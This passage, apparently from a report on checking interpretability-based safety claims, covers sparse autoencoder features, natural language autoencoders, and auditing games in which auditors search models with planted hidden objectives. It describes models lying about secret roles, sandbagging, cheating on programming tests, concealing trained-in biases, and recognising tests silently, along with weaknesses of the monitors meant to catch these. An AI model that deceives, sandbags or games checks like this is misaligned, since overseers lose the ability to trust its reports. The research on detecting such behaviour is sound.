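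Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five of their models, the top 50 features were less likely to have a match in another run than features chosen at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The dominant direction is again the cause. A dictionary can represent it with one feature that points the same way, or with several that point partly that way and whose other components cancel out, and each run learns a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the match rate for the top 50 in the affected models rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

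A claim may still hold even if the feature it describes doesn't recur. Delisle and Tan cite *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) for the finding that individual features often fail to recur, although the wider spaces they span largely do. Features that point in similar directions can also have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the model's output when removed.

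In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from large dictionaries into smaller ones, one at a time. Reconstruction improved when a feature added information the small dictionary lacked, and got worse when it duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds among GPT-2 dictionaries, so the small ones were incomplete. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that its Mythos Preview dictionary was too small to have a feature for graders. Training a larger dictionary would test this directly.

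Bigger dictionaries aren't necessarily better, though. Training favours using few features at once, so a large dictionary may learn "blue square" as one feature where a small one has "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, one "deception" feature in a small dictionary might correspond to a dozen narrower ones in a large one, and a developer who monitored only one of those would miss most cases. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

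### Testing the label

Before writing any new texts, an outsider should find out whether the existing label score depends on the label at all. One common test is called *fuzzing*. A language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and has to say whether they fit the label. Chen found that Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 almost gave the answer away. The passages where the feature was active were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 percent of them the activation peaked at the ninth. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token had a mark, then measured its balanced accuracy:

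balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

The rule scored 0.979 on 500 features, and the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. The rule's exact score depends on how Chen reconstructed the marks, and it drops to 0.880 when the marks in the inactive examples are in random positions. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

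The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a test that someone can pass without reading the label can't show that the label is good. Shuffling the labels is a simple control. Chen gave one scoring model passages cut at random points, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had labels from other features.

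Other scores may not show whether the label or the feature is bad. For dictionaries trained on image models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with label scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes measures that need no written label and compares them with human judgements. These measures could help to distinguish a bad label from a bad feature.

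To test a safety claim, the outsider then needs new passages, ideally set aside before anyone settles on a label for the feature. Some should be clear examples of the property, and some should contain it without the usual vocabulary, such as a lie in bland, polite language. Near misses are just as important. For "deception", these might include an honest news report about fraud, a novel with a lying character, a sincere mistake, and a poker bluff that everyone at the table expects. A feature that is active on all of these responds to deception as a topic, so its activity during a safety test is poor evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

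Features can also fail to activate when they should. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which each had a secret role and could win most easily by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. When the researchers examined the lies with Gemma Scope, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of them. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The study is preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, but its result is what one would expect if the labels came mostly from passages that discuss deception.

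### How many alarms are right

Suppose a "deception" feature passes these tests well. It is active on 90 percent of deceptive passages and on only 2 percent of others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Now suppose a developer uses it to search a million passages, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive:

- 1,000 passages are deceptive, and the feature is active on 900 of them.
- 999,000 passages are not deceptive, and the feature is active on 19,980 of them.

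The developer gets 20,880 alarms, of which 900, or about 4 percent, are right. The feature hasn't got any worse, but there are so many harmless passages that 2 percent of them far outnumber the deceptive ones.

The feature is still useful for screening. Staff would read about 23 flagged passages for each real case, instead of about 1,000 passages chosen at random. This supports filtering passages and reviewing the alarms, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview transcripts, but it doesn't justify quoting a single alarm as proof. How much one alarm proves also depends on what else is known. If other evidence already gives a 1 in 10 chance that a passage is deceptive, an alarm from the same feature raises it to 83 percent.

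The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent for half the alarms in the search to be right. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 harmless passages without a single false alarm. Paulo and Belrose's label tests used 100 inactive passages per feature, which is reasonable for comparing dictionaries but too few to measure rates that small. Random passages also contain few near misses, so a false-alarm rate measured on them may be lower than the rate on the transcripts a safety team searches.

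### Intervening on the feature

If the claim is causal, the outsider has to change the feature and watch the output. For an activation x and a feature with direction d and strength z, the two basic changes are:

steering: x + a × d, where a is the chosen amount

removal: x − z × d

Making the same change along random directions of equal length shows how much disturbance to expect from any change of that size. Anthropic's train-station controls served a similar purpose.

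Researchers usually pick features for such experiments because they are active when the behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this activity is a poor guide to what an intervention will do. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

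They had more success with the *gradient*, which measures how a tiny change in each number of the activation affects the output. In the three-number example from the start, removing the second feature subtracts (0, 1.2, 1.6). If the gradient of the answer's log-probability is (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the predicted change is −(1.2 × 0.2) + (1.6 × 0.3), or +0.24, so removing the feature should make the answer more likely. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradient predictions had the correct direction in 91 to 97 percent of removals that had any effect. Predictions from a probe that related the feature's activity to the answer were right in 17 to 35 percent. This may be partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change from removing a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which is another reason recorded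 activations can't support a causal claim.

A readable feature isn't necessarily good for steering, either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries on three models and ranked them by label score and by how well their features steered the model's replies. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the dictionary with better labels was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. Selecting the features that changed the model's predictions most improved steering by about half, but the correlation disappeared.

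DeLeeuw and colleagues tried steering too, using Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, which shows that the steering tool worked and that the fault lay with the deception features or their labels.

A large effect from removing a feature can also be misleading. In the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan studied, many of the features whose removal did the most damage were ones that cancel one another out. When one is removed, the rest no longer cancel, which leaves an error that has little to do with the removed feature's label. Retraining the dictionary with another seed would reveal this, because the same feature would be unlikely to appear again.

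### Comparing with a plain probe

Much of this work is unnecessary if a simple classifier detects the property equally well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with probes that used Gemma Scope features.

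They tested whether a researcher who already had the ordinary methods would gain anything from adding the dictionary. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of texts and scored it on another, because someone who tries many dictionaries and reports whichever does best on the test will find a winner by luck. They chose the dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the options slightly lowered the average score.

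Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help more when data are poor, which might be expected because their features are already close to human concepts. They trained probes with as few as two examples, with very uneven classes, and with wrong answers for up to half of the training examples. They also tested the probes on altered texts, for instance in another language. The dictionary gave no meaningful overall advantage in any of these conditions, and it often did worse on the altered texts. The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

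One explanation is that a reconstruction leaves out information. In the three-number example, the probe for "this is a test" stopped working once the dictionary's error was removed. When a plain probe beats the dictionary, the dictionary has lost some of the information in the activations. When the two perform equally well, the dictionary adds only a readable label to the claim, and that label needs its own evidence.

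Readable features sometimes help explain a failure. A language model reviewed the labels of the eight features in a dictionary probe meant to detect sentences that mention a living room. One label was about living rooms and another was about objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room feature improved the probe's performance on altered texts. The same kind of pruning didn't work for another task because the probe needed all eight features.

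### What a dictionary can find that a probe cannot

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the disappointing results for dictionaries come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting it or steering towards it. Dictionaries have done better when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is. Researchers have used them to ask which ideas in a headline predict that people will click on it, and what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. Probes are not suited to such questions because researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe to detect it.

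This is a strong defence, and it fits how safety researchers use dictionaries. Anthropic found the rise of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by examining features. Probes would have revealed it only if someone had already thought to build one for it.

Searching so widely produces false leads. If a researcher compares two groups of transcripts on 65,000 features, and each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false positive, about 650 features will seem to differ by chance. Real differences can also be uninteresting. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features separated prompts that led a model into insider trading from prompts it refused. But the most useful features had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that they may have picked up differences in the prompts' wording rather than a decision to break the rules. A new set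 of prompts with the wording held constant would help distinguish these explanations. Because the researchers would by then know what they were looking for, they could use a plain probe.

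## A worked case: outside tests of natural language autoencoders

A dictionary can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to interpret each feature. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) skips that step by describing an activation directly in English. Several claims in Anthropic's system cards rely on NLAs, including the finding that Mythos Preview's activations referred to a grader the model never mentioned. In May 2026, Anthropic published enough for outsiders to test the method, though only on other developers' models.

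### How an NLA works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description a few hundred tokens long. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone.

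Training has two stages:

1. *Warm start.* A fresh copy of the model has never met an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. So the researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text as a guess at what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the texts, never the activations.
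2. *Joint training.* The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training makes the descriptions that gave the closest match more likely, and the reconstructor learns from the same attempts. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start.

Researchers score an NLA, like a dictionary, by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), using the reconstructor's output in place of the dictionary's sum. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and Anthropic's finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE went up.

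### What Anthropic claimed and released

The claim that matters most for safety testing is that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised a test without saying so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grader model judge whether each description showed awareness of being evaluated. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

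Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the resulting rates were 16 percent in a test of destructive coding (where the model never voiced any suspicion), 26 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent in real claude.ai conversations.

These figures depend on how many tokens are sampled per transcript, in this case 50. If the grader's hits were scattered at random, a rate of 26 percent would require only 0.6 percent of descriptions to show awareness, and sampling 200 tokens would raise the rate to 70 percent. Real hits probably cluster, which would make the effect smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the measure gave a lower rate than a count of the model's open remarks about being tested, apparently because few of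 the sampled tokens fell near those remarks.

The comparisons came out as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering against it lowered the measure. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

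The researchers had more direct evidence for other claims. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the NLA's descriptions suggested a plan to end it on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two rebuilt activations. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

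The researchers found better corroboration in the case where the model replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. They then found training data of this kind. Because the NLA had no part in producing the data that confirmed their prediction, the descriptions are hard to dismiss as invention in this case.

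Outsiders can repeat little of this work, as a third experiment shows. A system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering the model to match produced odd answers more often than steering it in a random direction. But the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the setup and appeared not to be reproducible through Claude's public API.

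Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclosed the method's main weakness, *confabulation*, the invention of false details. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

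Anthropic released the training code and trained NLAs for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. The download page, *NLA Models* (kitft), lists a verbaliser and a reconstructor for each of several models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Anthropic released no NLA for Claude. A verbaliser is a full copy of the target model with some further training, so publishing the one for Opus 4.6 would come close to publishing Opus 4.6 itself.

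### False descriptions can score almost as well

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, reports an FVE of 0.712 for the public NLAs on text kept out of training, well within the range Anthropic published. As with the fabricated canvassing survey, though, reproducing the headline number is little evidence that the underlying material is sound.

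Two researchers tested this by changing only the summaries used in the warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another on summaries written to be false. A language model then judged what share of the claims in the finished descriptions were plausible. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the results:

| Warm-start summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after joint training |
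|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims were implausible, its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary NLA's. Joint training also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less plausible while raising their score. These figures come from one fairly small model, and Denamganaï notes that whether a language model is a valid judge is an open question. In Anthropic's NLAs for Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the decline in plausibility may be specific to this model or training run. Still, the near-tie in FVE shows that an NLA can score highly with almost no plausible claims.

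A false detail can still carry information. If a text mentions Mike and the description gives the name as James, the wrong name can indicate to the reconstructor that the text concerns a man referred to by his first name. The LessWrong post describes a test of which words matter most, using 400 descriptions from an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. Yet a judge model found no support in the text for about 90 percent of the specific details.

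This result can be reconciled with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, since a swapped name gives the reconstructor wrong information, while a deleted name only gives it less information. If the LessWrong result generalizes, FVE depends mostly on the details that Anthropic advises readers not to trust.

### Picking out the true description

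Someone using an NLA to oversee a model needs to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real chatbot conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the NLA's description and up to eight competing ones into activations. The NLA's description won a comparison if its reconstructed activation was closer in direction to the real activation than the competitor's was.

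Against descriptions of other conversations, it won all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won 60.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. The second figure covers only 35 conversations, because Denamganaï kept only rivals whose meaning a judge model agreed had changed. With a standard error of 6.7 points, the usual 95 percent interval is:

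60.2 ± 1.96 × 6.7 = 47.1 to 73.3 percent

Denamganaï calculated the interval by resampling the conversations and got 47.1 to 72.8 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, so the result is consistent with guessing. They also include 70 percent, so the result doesn't show that the NLA is useless for this task. If the estimate and the spread stayed the same, the interval would exclude 50 percent with about 58 conversations.

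The rivals are so hard to reject because one false claim barely changes the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's output is normally about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one word moves the output by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so a rival with one false claim increases the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewordings that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the error is more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim is true.

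Denamganaï had expected the two halves of the NLA to develop a private code that only looked like English, but found little sign of one. When another model reworded the descriptions, the median damage was 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similarly found that translating descriptions into French reduced FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses the problem by scoring descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbaliser.

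A more serious weakness than the experiment's size is that Denamganaï treats the NLA's original description as true, which is doubtful when other tests find so many false claims. If a claim was already false, altering it only replaces one falsehood with another, leaving the reconstructor no correct version to pick. Suppose a fifth of the altered claims had originally been true, and the reconstructor always picked the original version of those but chose at random on the rest. It would then pick the original 60 percent of the time on average (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The 60.2 percent result may therefore partly reflect the verbaliser's confabulation instead of the reconstructor's failure to detect a false claim. Either problem would be bad for an overseer, but the two would need different remedies.

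The claims in this test were also only about the contents of the conversation, which an overseer could check by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, where an NLA would be most valuable, because nobody has an independent record of them.

### Reading an activation or guessing its text

An activation contains much information about the text that produced it. A verbaliser could recover the gist of that text and then write what a model would plausibly think about it, as Claude did for the warm start. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows that methods of this general type can succeed on earlier benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. Denamganaï also cites a finding by Audrey Anurin that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor was able to use descriptions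 from another model's verbaliser, losing the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from joint training. Descriptions that depended heavily on one model's peculiarities should not have transferred that well.

Other results are more favourable. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the copies. Subtraction removes much of what the models share, including their representations of the prompt, so the NLA is unlikely to have found the word by summarising the prompt.

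*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a November 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows programme, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that gave the answer away. Each question was posed in 32 wordings, and for almost all of them Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the document itself. This would be surprising if the descriptions only summarised the text. The documents did contain the relevant information, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The NLA therefore seems to have extracted information that Qwen had encoded but could not readily report.

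Bazzani and Mossing had less success identifying causes. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing checked the judge's decisions by also asking Qwen each question without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

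### Identifying a state without explaining it

The hint test bears on an argument by the philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they distinguish the part of a description that picks out an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of these words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the remark about bad news, or replacing it with a false one about the reader's social class, would not lower the score.

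The rabbit experiment seems to count against this, because editing the description changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word "mouse" made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the evidence about what this activation does came from steering the model and watching its output. They are right, so the experiment supports the description of the planned rhyme, but FVE alone would not have.

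They apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's comparisons show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being tested, or it could reflect only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published examples that make this a serious concern. Their grader counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognise a familiar format without drawing any conclusion about whether it is being observed.

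Anthropic's partial control was real traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which can look much like a safety test. The measure stayed low on that traffic, but this result doesn't rule out that benchmark formatting raises it. Exam questions that real students paste into Claude would be a better control for that, because they look like benchmark items but aren't tests of the model.

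Šekrst and Geld propose that developers check a sample of explanatory claims by intervening on the model, report those claims separately from the identifying details, and assume that claims nobody can check are wrong at least as often as those that can be checked. The last proposal is the weakest, since an NLA could be more accurate about a model's plans than about names in a text. The first would take more work but would test the claims used in safety arguments.

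### Repairs to the training

Because Anthropic had released the code, outsiders could try to fix the method as well as criticise it. The LessWrong post describes adding a reward for the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that appear in the source text. After 800 more training steps, that share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the falsehoods were not necessary for reconstruction. The experiment covers one model, and its check is based on exact matches, so a verbaliser can raise its score by quoting more of the text.

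Bazzani and Mossing tried a broader set of fixes. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, added information from earlier tokens, and had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. Across three training runs, the combination improved most of their test scores. Penalising false claims from the start of training worked badly because the descriptions became vague and hedged.

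They also found that, early in training, descriptions became better at naming a book's period and a plausible method for solving a maths problem, but then got worse as reconstruction continued to improve. This fits the decline in plausible claims in the warm-start experiment.

Their work is limited to a single model with 8 billion weights and relies heavily on language models as judges. Results on a test of whether descriptions reveal invented facts varied so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare NLAs. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper, so this is only partly an outside check, although the two have released their code. The judge was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it could not verify them. The repair therefore makes an NLA more accurate about the text, but their work does not directly test whether the NLA's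 account of the model's thinking is true.

### The figures for Claude

The release let people outside the original team show within six months that descriptions can be mostly false even when FVE is high, that further training can make descriptions less useful, and that a different reward can reduce the false details. They tested open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, which doesn't establish how far the findings apply to Claude.

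None of the outside tests could check the 16 and 26 percent figures for Opus 4.6. Rerunning the analysis behind them would require the original transcripts and activations, and the Claude verbaliser, which Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic could still publish the verbaliser's descriptions for the public benchmarks. Fifty descriptions of 500 tokens for each of 500 transcripts would come to 12.5 million tokens, or about 50 megabytes of text. Outsiders could then apply a stricter definition of awareness, leave out descriptions that only mention a benchmark's format, and see how much of the 26 percent remained. They would still have to trust that the descriptions accurately reflected the activations.

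## Measuring what an inspection misses with planted behaviours

Even if Anthropic published the weights of Opus 4.6, outsiders would have trouble checking a claim that the model has no secret loyalty or hidden objective. If someone finds a suspicious feature, others can test it, but an inspection that finds nothing could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the inspectors missed something. They can't tell which from the weights alone, because they have no list of the model's traits to check their results against.

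No one can try every input. For example, researchers have trained a model to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. A tester could hold thousands of conversations with it and never see the bias.

Researchers can measure how often an inspection misses things by training a known trait into an open-weight model, giving the model to auditors who don't know the trait, and counting how often they find it with each kind of access. AI researchers call a model with a *planted behaviour* a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The Kepler space telescope's team tested its planet search with artificial signals for the same reason. A fair test also includes models without a planted behaviour, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a trait.

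### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers in its training would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This suggests that deeper access helps, but because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the internals contributed on its own.

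Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI agents that could chat with it, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent.

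Auditors did much worse in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. The other three were honest but had harmless oddities. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The probes pointed to a sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust.

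In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a jump in scores didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors ended with two of five right, the same score they would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

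### AuditBench and Pando

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of traits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, producing 56 models, and trained each model not to disclose its behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

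| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
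| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools only made the agent's prompting more varied. Tools that read or alter internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the recipe that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on two others. Dictionaries gave little benefit on average for any recipe.

The tools did help in individual cases. One set of models had a bias against AI regulation that showed only when a user discussed specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary, whose features for AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. It found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the helper-model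 tools.

Sometimes a tool produced a good clue and the agent failed to follow it up. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. A more capable investigator might have found it from the same clue, so AuditBench measures a tool and its user together.

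*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that an internals tool can look useful when good prompting would have revealed the same thing. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models explained their decisions truthfully, a third had no training in explaining them, and a third gave a confident false explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted 90 more.

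For the models not trained to explain themselves, the agent predicted 75.0 percent of decisions correctly without any tool. *Relevance patching*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, raised this to 79.7 percent. The agent scored 74.9 percent with dictionary features and 73.3 percent with circuit tracing, both within the margin of error of its score without a tool. For the truthful models, an agent that read the explanations had the highest score, 81.8 percent.

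Zhong and colleagues then looked at what the tools had picked up. Relevance patching gave clearly higher scores to facts that were in the rule, but dictionary features separated those facts from the rest no better than chance. This may be because both benchmarks used public dictionaries trained on the original models, before anyone planted a behaviour in them. A developer could train a dictionary on the finished model, and that dictionary might do better.

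### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared internals tools with a transcript-only auditor on behaviours that arose naturally. Their software ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything unexpected. An investigating agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short function would return in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

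Such experiments provide known answers against which to check predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second agent the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent could also use activation oracles, NLAs or dictionaries. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with agents based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

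The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is a strong null result for tools that only read activations, but it isn't evidence against steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because an agent that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The agent also had to explain a behaviour it could already see, which is a different task from finding a hidden one.

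### What a perfect score allows

Suppose an inspection finds 30 of 30 planted traits. If its true miss rate is m, and each trait is an independent test, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − m)^30. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − m)^30 = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

So the inspection could miss as many as 9.5 percent of such traits and still get a perfect score one time in twenty. With a single miss among the 30, the limit rises to 14.9 percent. More traits bring it down slowly:

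| Traits planted, all found | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

This works only if the behaviours differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours. For a tool that succeeded on all 56, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 5.2 percent if the models were independent tests, but closer to 19.3 percent if a tool that finds a behaviour under one recipe tends to find it under the others. Running the same agent 16 times on each model gives a better estimate for that model but adds no new behaviours.

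A measured miss rate shows how much reassurance a clean inspection should give. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden trait, and that the inspection never flags a clean model. After an inspection finds nothing:

chance the trait is present = (0.1 × m) ÷ (0.1 × m + 0.9)

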